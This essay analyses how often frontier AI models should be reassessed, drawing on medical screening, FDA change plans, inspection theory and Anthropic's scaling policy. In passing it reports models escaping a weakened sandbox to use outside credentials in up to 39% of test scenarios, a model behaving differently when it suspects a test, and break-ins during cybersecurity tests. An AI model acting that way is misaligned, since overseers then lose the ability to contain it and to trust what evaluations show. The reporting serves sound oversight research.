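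Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some of an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when a condition fails. For Mythos 5, a finding might hold only while the model has no internet access and a named version of the safeguards is running. Stating conditions seems more useful than setting an expiry date alone, because a customer could switch on internet access the day after the audit.

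### Jumps in both directions

When the weights do change, a model's abilities can jump sharply. Kimi K3 scored 33% on a hacking test, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot had tried to prevent this by reducing the model's offensive abilities, amid fears that increasingly autonomous AI would lead to more hacking (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

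K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 33% for K3, even though cyberattack material had been removed from its training. Without that removal it would have scored 90.5%, so the general gains in ability were much larger than the deliberate cut. Maier reports that Moonshot used substantially more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) across hundreds of kinds of task. An assessor who treated K3.1 Pro as the same system because it had the same base would have carried over K3's score of 33%.

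Another Chinese company, Z.ai, also produced a large gain by training an existing model further. It made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the new model had the best score of any model in Z.ai's own runs of CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws. The improvement was large enough that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights while it tested their safety.

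Anthropic's models are an example in the other direction. The company tested them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a program can reach, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Pogorelec. The rate fell by a factor of about twelve between June's model and September's, even though the later models were generally more capable. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% is probably not meaningful. Mythos 5.2 often considers that it may be in a test, so some of the drop from 39% could reflect suspicion rather than better behaviour.

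A single release can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, but worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent without its production safeguards, it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often. Whether the new model is riskier depends on which of these someone is worried about.

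Many releases bring only small changes. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in chemical and biological abilities. But in April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. The typical change between versions is a poor predictor of the largest, so any reassessment interval has to allow for jumps.

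These cases suggest treating ability and behaviour differently. A developer's next model can usually do whatever the last one could, so if an old assessment found a dangerous ability, it is reasonable to keep safeguards in place. A finding that the old model lacked the ability is only weak evidence that its successor lacks it too. For behaviour, such as a tendency to leave the sandbox, it is hard to predict even whether the next model will show more or less of it. Mythos 5's 39% would have been as misleading about Opus 5.5 as K3's 33% was about K3.1 Pro.

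### Old models stay in use

Customers may keep using the previous model for months after a new release, and it may also run inside the new product, as Opus 4.8 did in Fable 5. Anthropic's risk reports cover every publicly deployed model, not just the latest.

Models with public weights are the hardest to deal with. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3. Anyone can copy the 1.4 terabytes of data, run the model offline, beyond any central monitoring, and quickly remove its safeguards, according to the news site Forkast. Moonshot can't recall those copies, whereas Anthropic could switch off an old Claude model on its own servers.

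The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The institute estimated that open models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap holds, an ability that a developer finds today in a closed model with safeguards will be available in open models without them in about half a year.

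An open model can also become more dangerous after its developer has turned to newer models. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into a stronger hacking model by fine-tuning alone. Outsiders with a copy of a model's weights can fine-tune it too, though few have a large company's computing power. They can also connect it to better tools than existed when the developer tested it.

A doctor who finds at a repeat visit that a patient's risk has crossed the threshold can prescribe a statin, but a developer that finds the same about an open model can't add safeguards to copies that other people hold. The finding can still help defenders decide, for instance, which software to repair first. But the assessment before the weights are released matters most, which is why Z.ai's delay made sense.

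### The case for grouping similar models

Anthropic already carries evidence from one model to the next. In its card for Opus 5, it started from its earlier assessment of Fable 5, which it had rated as a very low risk for catastrophe through misalignment (a model acting on goals its developer didn't intend). Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies or skill at covert action that would weaken the earlier judgment, so Anthropic rated Opus 5's risk very low too.

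Anthropic also says it may leave out the most laborious studies, such as uplift trials, for models that aren't at the frontier. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The company's policy allows it to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

One reason for doing this is to save time. Under the same policy, outside reviewers are asked to comment on a risk report within 30 days. A reviewer who took that long over every new Claude model would have only about a week before the next one arrived. Doctors don't repeat every test at every visit either. If a new model is weaker than one that developers have examined thoroughly, and has the same safeguards, they may learn very little from a full set of studies.

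Grouping models also helps with the shortage of data, because a family can build up incident-free system-years faster than any one model. But this only works if the models in the family have roughly the same risk. Averaging Mythos 5's 39% with Opus 5.5's 3.3% gives 21%, which is far from both figures.

### The case against

Judging whether two models are similar requires good tests. On automated tests of chemical and biological ability, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this area. That conclusion may well have been right, but someone with only the automated results could have ranked Opus 5 higher.

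Small differences between releases also add up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's tests of its November model, mostly agrees with the company's decisions but doubts that its method would catch a sudden change in advance. In one exercise he quotes, expert teams produced scientific reports with a model's help. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without a model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. Mowshowitz calls the overall results a modest improvement, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. However, a few more improvements of that size would produce a very different model.

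Suppose a developer counts a new model as similar if it is no more than 10% riskier than the last. After ten releases, which takes just over a year at Anthropic's pace, the risk could be 2.6 times what it was at the start, even though every model passed the comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices by comparing them with one already on the market, and critics have long complained that a chain of these comparisons can end with a device quite unlike the first. Comparing every new model with the same fixed reference, as well as with its predecessor, would prevent this drift.

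The most serious problem is that when a new assessment relies on an old one, it inherits any errors. Anthropic rated Opus 5's alignment risk as very low on July 24, partly because it had rated Fable 5 that way. Six days later it disclosed the first of the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. By September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the risk at low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. Because the earlier ratings weren't independent, their agreement was less reassuring than it seemed. Grouping the models did allow the company to revise its view of all of them in a single report.

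That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), cites experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists among its limitations the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Both points are reasonable. Experience with a family of models makes a bad surprise less likely, but it provides little protection when a new model is unlike the rest of the family.

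So it makes sense to group models for some purposes and not for others. One way to divide the evidence would be:

| Evidence from the old model | Use for the new one |
|---|---|
| It had a dangerous ability | Assume the new model has it too, unless strong tests show otherwise |
| It lacked a dangerous ability | Test again |
| It behaved well or badly | Test again, since the change could go either way |
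| Its safeguards resisted attack | Keep as a starting point if the safeguards are the same, and repeat the attacks |
| The company protected its weights well | Carry over until the company's security or the likely thieves change |
| Estimates of attackers' numbers and aims | Carry over until there is news about attackers |

Where possible, testers should run the old and new models through the same tests at the same time. If the old model's score has changed since its first assessment, the test is probably different or the result is noisy. This comparison requires developers to keep old models available to testers after customers stop using them.

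### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem with AI. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is manageable for a hip implant but awkward for a program that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device, so that the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without a new application.

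Under the agency's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test it and deliver the update, including the results the updated program must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A change that fails the tests can't go ahead under the plan, and one the plan doesn't cover may need a new application.

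The table applies this to an invented program that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays, and to a frontier model on a developer's own servers.

| Part of the plan | X-ray program | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The version the FDA cleared | Exact weights, safeguards, tools, permissions and groups of users |
| Permitted changes | Retraining on scans from more hospitals | A faster version, or filters that block fewer harmless requests |
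| Required result | Finds at least 92% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of scans | No more successful attacks than a fixed reference model, and use of out-of-bounds files below 5% |
| If the test fails | Keep the old version | Keep the old version |
| Outside the plan | Looking for cancer as well | Internet access, public weights, or a much longer period of training |

The plan would have to limit results as well as methods. Moonshot got from K3 to K3.1 Pro roughly by doing more reinforcement learning on the same base, which sounds like a routine update. If a plan had permitted that method without limiting the hacking score, the jump from 33% to 81% would have gone through without review.

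It would also have to specify the testing effort, including the model's tools and number of attempts, because otherwise a developer could meet a limit by testing less thoroughly. The number of runs matters too. If a model used out-of-bounds files in 3.1% of runs, it would take about 400 runs to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 5%.

A plan of this kind would address one of Mowshowitz's complaints, that Anthropic doesn't make clear how high a result would have to be to cross its next biological threshold. A developer that sets the figure beforehand can't see a higher result and then decide it is still acceptable. But Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will settle the question. A limit based on a poor test might be worse than relying on judgment, especially if developers trained their models to pass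 the test.

The FDA's approach depends on a narrow intended use. Retraining an X-ray program on more scans won't teach it to hack. A frontier model is used much more broadly, and training that improves it at hundreds of tasks may also improve an ability that nobody thought to list. As long as the developer can still withdraw the update, advance approval could work for faster versions, adjusted filters and perhaps light fine-tuning, but a new flagship model would need its own assessment.

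## How can the right interval be calculated?

A developer can calculate a reassessment interval from how fast a dangerous ability is growing, how far it is below the threshold, and how long it takes to respond. British researchers did something similar with two million patient records when they estimated how long patients take to cross a risk threshold. No comparable records exist for AI systems, so several of the inputs below are invented, but the calculation still shows what the interval depends on.

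### The average wait

Suppose a developer assesses a system every T months, and the system is equally likely to cross the threshold at any moment between two assessments. The crossing goes unnoticed for nearly T months if it happens just after an assessment, and for almost no time if it happens just before the next one, so the average delay is T/2 months.

If people cross the risk threshold at evenly spread times, their average wait for the next check is half the interval, or 2.5 years for five-yearly checks. Gu and colleagues calculated nearly the same figure from the British records, 2.49 years overall, with 2.54 for women and 2.45 for men. On the same assumption, if an AI developer assessed its systems every six months, the average wait between a system crossing a threshold and its next assessment would be three months.

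Whether three months is acceptable depends on how much the risk can rise in that time. A long wait was acceptable for the non-smoker because his risk rose slowly, but an AI system could go much further past a threshold in three months.

### From a growth rate to a crossing time

Suppose an ability doubles every D months and is now m times below the threshold. It has to double log2(m) times to get there, so:

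crossing time = D × log2(m)

If D is four months and m is 4, the ability needs two doublings and crosses after eight months.

The same formula works for the non-smoker. His risk rose from 15.3% to 19.5% in five years. At that rate, it would double every 14.3 years. The 20% threshold was 1.307 times his starting risk, so his crossing time was 14.3 × log2(1.307), or about 5.5 years, which matches the earlier result.

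The right interval depends on how fast the risk is rising as well as how far it is from the threshold. For women whose risk is just under the British threshold, Gu and colleagues recommend reassessment after three years if they are under 65 but after one year if they are older. Both groups start at a similar distance from the threshold, but the older women's risk rises faster.

An ability that doubles every four months grows 1.7-fold in three months, 2.8-fold in six and about 33,000-fold in five years. Growth may not continue at that rate for five years, but if it did, a five-year interval would be safe only for a system that started at less than 1/33,000 of the threshold.

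### Measured doubling times

The best-known growth rate comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In METR's first paper on this measure, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then seemed to speed up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days, or 4.4 months, in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) misreports the finding of METR's original chart as four months, though that figure is close to the 2025 rate.

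*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to measuring research skill. A model proposes experiments on one of eight AI research problems, a second model (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes the code and runs them, and the first model studies the results and decides what to try next. Each model is compared with a human expert's best attempt. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing time to reach a certain score and the model needed ten, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the expert's efficiency. Among the leading models, efficiency doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that.

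The same runs give a much slower rate if we ignore computing time and look only at how good the final result was. By that measure, performance doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The two rates are compatible because scores tend to improve slowly late in a run, so a model that is only slightly better than the expert can reach the expert's final score much earlier.

The table uses each rate for a system that is four times below its threshold.

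| Measure | Doubling time | Crossing time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length since 2019, as of March 2025 | 7 months | 14 months | 1.8-fold | 380-fold |
| Task length, 2025 | 4.4 months | 9 months | 2.6-fold | 12,000-fold |
| Research efficiency, since December 2025 | 3.0 months | 6 months | 4-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Quality of final research result, 2023–2026 | 14.6 months | 29 months | 1.3-fold | 17-fold |

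So two measures taken from the same experiments give crossing times of six months and 29 months. Before calculating anything, a developer has to decide which measure the threshold uses. A system may cross a threshold for "as good as an expert, in half the time" long before or after it crosses one for "results twice as good as an expert's".

The growth rate can also change without much notice. In early December 2025, the earlier efficiency trend implied that a fourfold gain would take 28 months. At the rate that followed, it took six. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration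 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The developer may therefore be the only party able to calculate its own interval properly.

### Does a doubling always take the same time?

The formula assumes that going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is as hard as going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that this is only partly true. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Getting from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A doubling time measured while models were progressing through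 tasks shorter than 30 minutes would be too short for longer tasks.

AI systems may be further from the threshold on real work than their results on test tasks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at four months each would add 20 months to the estimated time until a system crosses the threshold. Naam also found that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October.

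That is a good reason to distrust the short crossing times for thresholds about research or office work, but it seems weaker for hacking. An attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in worked, much as METR's software can check whether a model completed a task, and developers can train models on problems of that kind by reinforcement learning. The faster rates therefore look like the safer assumption for hacking.

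Some abilities have no usable doubling time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update as evidence relevant to the acceleration of AI research. The update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The ratings improved, but they can't be converted into a doubling time in months.

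### Leaving time to act

Finding out that a system has crossed a threshold on the day it crosses is too late if the safeguards take two months to build. The developer has to fit in the interval, the assessment and the work on safeguards before the crossing:

interval + assessment time + safeguard time ≤ crossing time

Suppose the crossing time is eight months, an assessment takes one month and safeguards take two. The interval can then be at most five months.

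One month is plausible for the assessment. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days for its preliminary evaluation. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model's time horizon takes one to two weeks or more, because tasks break and people have to review runs for cheating. A broader assessment would take longer. The two months for safeguards are a guess, since no developer seems to have published how long they take.

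Reversing the calculation gives the distance from the threshold that each interval requires. The table uses the same four-month doubling time and three months for assessment and safeguards.

| Reassessment interval | The ability must be at least this far below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 4.8 times |
| 12 months | 13 times |
| 5 years | 55,000 times |

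If an ability is below the threshold by less than a factor of 1.7, no interval is short enough, because the ability will cross the threshold before the developer can finish the next assessment and add safeguards. The developer should start on the safeguards immediately. In practice, the developer would set a second, lower threshold for starting the work and keep the original one as the point by which the work must be complete.

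Aircraft engineers have a similar problem with metal fatigue. They estimate how long a crack takes to grow from the smallest size an inspector can find to the size at which the part fails. Then they divide that time by a safety factor, often two or three, so that inspectors get more than one chance to see the crack. With a factor of two, the five-month interval above would become two and a half months.

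A developer could also add a margin by assuming faster growth than the best estimate, as Gu and colleagues did by using the 10th percentile of crossing times rather than the median. Jaffe and Sherburn give a 95% range of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the recent doubling time of research efficiency. If we treat the uncertainty as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure has about a one in ten chance of being below 2.1 months. For a system four times below its threshold, the longest safe interval is three months if the doubling time is 3.0 months, the best estimate, but only about five weeks if it is 2.1 months.

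Weak elicitation also uses up some of the margin. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 think more between experiments, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and the total cost rose by 53%. The efficiency gain was worth 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate, though the uncertainty range included no gain. A developer that skipped the extra effort might have results that were already 1.4 months out of date on the day of the test, and should subtract that time from the interval.

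### When ability rises in steps

The smooth growth curve is really an average over releases, and ability may jump with any one of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon should have grown 1.5-fold in that period. It grew 2.4-fold, which is five months' growth. (The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true jump may have been tiny or very large.)

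For a jump, the useful quantity is the chance that a given release crosses the threshold. If each release has a probability p of doing so, the chance that at least one of n releases does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5% and four releases, that is 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%. It would be 4% if p were 1%, and 59% if p were 20%. Nobody has a good estimate of p, which must depend on how far below the threshold the last model was and how much more training the new one has had.

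Four releases in half a year is realistic. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, according to Maier (2026), *Both Columns, One Vendor* and Anthropic's announcements. Suppose an outside assessor had tested Anthropic's latest model on April 1 and again on October 1, and one of these releases had crossed a threshold. Customers would have been using that model for 168, 126, 69 or 9 days before the second test, depending on which release it was. The average is 93 days, about half the interval, so the T/2 rule still works when ability rises in steps.

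A developer could instead assess every model before releasing it. That would remove the wait for some kinds of crossing and leave it for others:

| How the system crosses the threshold | Average wait, assessed every 6 months | Wait if also assessed before every release |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, in customers' hands | 3 months | None, if the test detects it |
| New weights, used inside the company first | 3 months from first internal use | From first internal use until the assessment |
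| Better tools, wider permissions or fine-tuning after release | 3 months | Still 3 months |
| Any of these, if the test can't detect it | Until someone improves the test | Until someone improves the test |

Assessing before release helps most with the abrupt changes, which a smooth curve predicts worst. It doesn't help when a model becomes more dangerous while in use, so released models still need reassessment at regular intervals. Assessment before release helps only if the developer waits for the result and would act on it.

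One model's ability can cross a threshold even when the average across models isn't rising. Bell and colleagues describe a trial in which average blood pressure didn't change over 33 months, but about 20% of patients may have had a real rise or fall of at least 10 points. AI trend lines likewise describe the leading models as a group. One company's next model could be well above the line, and an interval based only on the trend would be too long for it.

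### False alarms and shared mistakes

The shorter intervals that have looked safer so far also produce more false alarms, because every test has some chance of reporting a crossing that hasn't happened. If that chance is 5% and the errors are independent, a developer that tests 12 times a year has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of at least one false alarm, compared with 18.5% for a developer that tests four times a year.

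A system close to the threshold will produce more false alarms than one far below it. For patients just below the treatment threshold, measurement variability alone produced a false-alarm rate of about 19%. A monthly AI test with that rate would give at least one false alarm in 92% of years.

The usual remedy is to repeat a test when the result is over the threshold and act only if both results agree. If each test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, both will do so 0.25% of the time, which reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm from 46% to 3%. However, the developer will also miss more real crossings. If a single test detects a real crossing 80% of the time, two tests will both detect it 64% of the time, so the developer will more often have to wait for another month's test. This raises the average wait from 0.75 months to 1.06, a delay of about nine days that would be worthwhile for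 most developers.

All of this assumes that the tests fail independently. If testers use the wrong prompts, or give a model too few attempts, they will probably make the same mistake next month. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the testing method can't detect the ability at all. Then the chance that 12 monthly tests all miss a real crossing is at least 10%. If the tests were independent and each missed one crossing in five, that chance would be about 4 in a billion.

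METR's time horizon estimates contain both random and shared errors. METR runs each task six times, which averages out some of the luck in a single run. But it compares every run of a task with the same uncertain estimate of how long the task takes a person. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible changes to the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, and running each task more times wouldn't reduce that error.

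In the eight-month example, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the crossing time by 4.8 months, so the true crossing time could be 3.2 months or 12.8 months. The error would cancel out if the developer had set the threshold using the same human times, for example at four times the horizon of a particular older model. It matters when the threshold comes from outside the test, such as "a month of a skilled hacker's work".

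Testing more often shortens the delay in finding a threshold crossing that the test can detect, but does very little to reveal one it can't. A developer with money for 12 identical tests a year might learn more by running six and spending the rest on finding out what those tests miss.

### Balancing the cost of testing against the cost of waiting

Engineers who maintain machinery have studied how often to inspect something that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a fire alarm. In a simple version of their theory, inspections cost money, undetected failures cost money for as long as they last, and the best interval minimises the total. The same calculation applies directly to re-auditing frontier AI systems.

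Let c be the cost of one assessment, r the number of crossings per year, and h the expected harm per year that a system does while it is above the threshold without the right safeguards. With an interval of T years, assessments cost c/T a year. Each crossing lasts T/2 years on average before anyone finds it, so crossings cost r × h × T/2 a year. The total is lowest when:

T = √(2c / (r × h))

Suppose an assessment costs $400,000 to run and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which costs $2 million in delays. The expected cost of each assessment, c, is then $500,000. If a system crosses a threshold once every two years and then does $20 million of expected harm per year until someone notices, the best interval is 0.32 years, or 3.8 months. At that interval, assessments and their false alarms cost the developer about $1.6 million a year, which equals the expected harm from late detection, as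 it always does at the best interval.

Because of the square root, errors in the inputs lead to smaller errors in the interval. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the calculated interval is twice as long as the best one, which raises the total cost by only 25%. But estimates of harm from AI could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, which would make the interval wrong by a factor of ten and the total cost five times the minimum.

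This calculation needs h, an expected yearly harm. A calibrated risk score would supply this figure, but nobody has it for AI. The deadline calculation needs only a threshold and a growth rate. A developer that can do both should probably use the shorter interval, since an interval that minimises average cost could still leave too little time to add safeguards.

When the chance of a crossing is the same every month, evenly spaced inspections are best. If the chance rises over time, inspections should get closer together. The risk-based schedules for patients follow the same pattern.

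### How much the answer depends on guesses

The five-month interval in the example assumes a four-month doubling time, a system at a quarter of its threshold, one month for the assessment and two months for safeguards. The table changes one of these inputs at a time.

| Change | Longest safe interval |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| Doubling time 1.7 months, the low end for research efficiency | 12 days |
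| Doubling time 3.0 months | 3 months |
| Doubling time 7 months | 11 months |
| Doubling time 14.6 months | 26 months |
| System really 2 times below the threshold | 1 month |
| System really 8 times below the threshold | 9 months |
| Assessment takes two weeks | 5.5 months |
| Safeguards take four months | 3 months |
| Safeguards take six months | 1 month |

The calculated intervals range from 12 days to more than two years, and most of that spread comes from the doubling time. The time needed to prepare safeguards also makes a large difference, and it is the input developers have the most control over. A developer that prepares safeguards before it needs them could safely use a longer interval without knowing anything more about the model.

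Five years is too long under nearly all of these assumptions. Even at the slowest measured rate, a doubling every 14.6 months, a five-year interval would be safe only for a system at about one-twentieth of its threshold.

The distance from the threshold is sometimes harder to establish than the growth rate, because many thresholds aren't numerical. Anthropic's policy has a nearly numerical one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company will treat it as met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report about Anthropic, reads that report as showing that the company has already met it.

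METR estimated the speed-up at about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The range extends well to either side of the threshold, so m could be about 1.5 or already below 1. If m is below 1, the speed-up has already crossed the threshold. If m is 1.5 and the speed-up doubles every four months, it will cross the threshold in a little over two months, which is less than the three months that the example allows for an assessment and new safeguards. Either way, the developer should be working on the safeguards now and can choose the date of the next assessment later.

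## How often are frontier AI systems reassessed now?

Developers mostly assess a frontier model when they release it. Some also do a wider review every three months to a year, and several laws now require reviews of some kind. Anthropic has published the most detailed schedule. It has changed that schedule more than once and explained why, so its policy is the best record of how a developer chooses the interval between reviews.

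### Anthropic's interval, from three months to six

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for a new round of evaluations after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or three months of post-training improvement through fine-tuning or better tools. Effective compute is a measure of training that combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods.

The policy also included a safety margin. The evaluations had to raise an alarm while a model would still need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. If a model narrowly avoided the alarm and its effective compute then grew fourfold before the next test, it would still be short by a factor of 1.5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives ninefold growth in a year as an example of a normal rate. At that rate, the fourfold growth would take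 7.6 months and the remaining factor of 1.5 another 2.2, leaving the company about two months to add safeguards. If progress were twice as fast, it would have about one.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. The teams had used the extra days to improve elicitation. Anthropic then extended the limit to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods.

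The late tests hardly mattered, because METR's time horizon was doubling about every 185 days in 2024, and at that rate an ability grows by about 1% in three days. The extension mattered more, because three extra months allow 41% growth. By this rough estimate, the longer interval was worthwhile only if rushed tests would have underestimated the models by a factor of more than 1.4. That is quite possible, since the number of attempts alone can change a result by far more. But the extra time helps only if testers use it to improve the tests.

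More seriously, Anthropic admitted in the same review that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. Its techniques couldn't predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while abilities were rising smoothly, but said it might need numerical predictions later. The new version of the policy replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates of how much further training would improve a model's results.

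A developer can't calculate a safe interval without knowing how far the system is from the threshold. In the earlier worked example, a system that was two times below the threshold instead of four could wait only one month instead of five. Anthropic doubled its interval in the same document where it acknowledged that it couldn't measure this distance well. The committees that chose five years for heart checks also had little data on how fast people approach the threshold, but a doctor could tell how far below it a patient was.

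### What the current version requires

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and still seems to be current. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing newer than the August risk report on Anthropic's policy page in November.

The main requirement is now a Risk Report every three to six months. It gives an overall judgment of risk based on models' abilities, possible routes to harm and safeguards, whereas the system card for a new model mostly covers what that model can do. The report covers public models and any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports considered. This includes any model that does large-scale research without supervision.

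Anthropic has to analyse the risks of some models without waiting for its next report. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed, it has to publish an analysis of the new model's risks. It has 30 days to do the same for an internal model once it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks. It may make that determination some time after staff begin using the model.

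Anthropic also decides what counts as "significantly" more capable, and many releases don't qualify. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic ran its policy evaluations on Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that it did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, so the system card was enough.

Anthropic's own staff write the Risk Reports, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve them. The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, in which Claude was the system being assessed.

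About once a year, an outside firm must check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This review doesn't cover whether the company's judgments were right, so Anthropic could pass it by producing reports on time even if their conclusions were wrong. An outside review of a report's substance is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can also ask for a review at any time.

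### How the schedule has worked so far

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the rewritten policy in February 2026 and its second on August 14, a little less than six months later. The second covers the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude Opus 5, the newest public model when the second report was published, came out on July 24, so the report didn't have to cover it.

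The policy permits a gap of up to 30 days between the coverage date and publication. Anthropic added this allowance in version 3.4 so that authors wouldn't have to work in recent changes at short notice. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on his blog thezvi, that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like "quite a while". If Anthropic takes the full six months over its next report, the last full assessment will be seven months out of date when the new one appears. Anthropic has announced new models on four dates since July 15. Each was assessed in its own system card, but no Risk Report has yet had to cover them.

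Outside review has taken longer still. METR examined the section on automated research in both reports. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable to the August report and agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR published this second review on November 5, 113 days after the coverage date, and by then Anthropic had released new models three more times. The review was part of a wider investigation with access to internal data, so METR had much more to do than comment on one section. The Trust had not requested any outside review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

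METR disagreed with Anthropic on one important point. It thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

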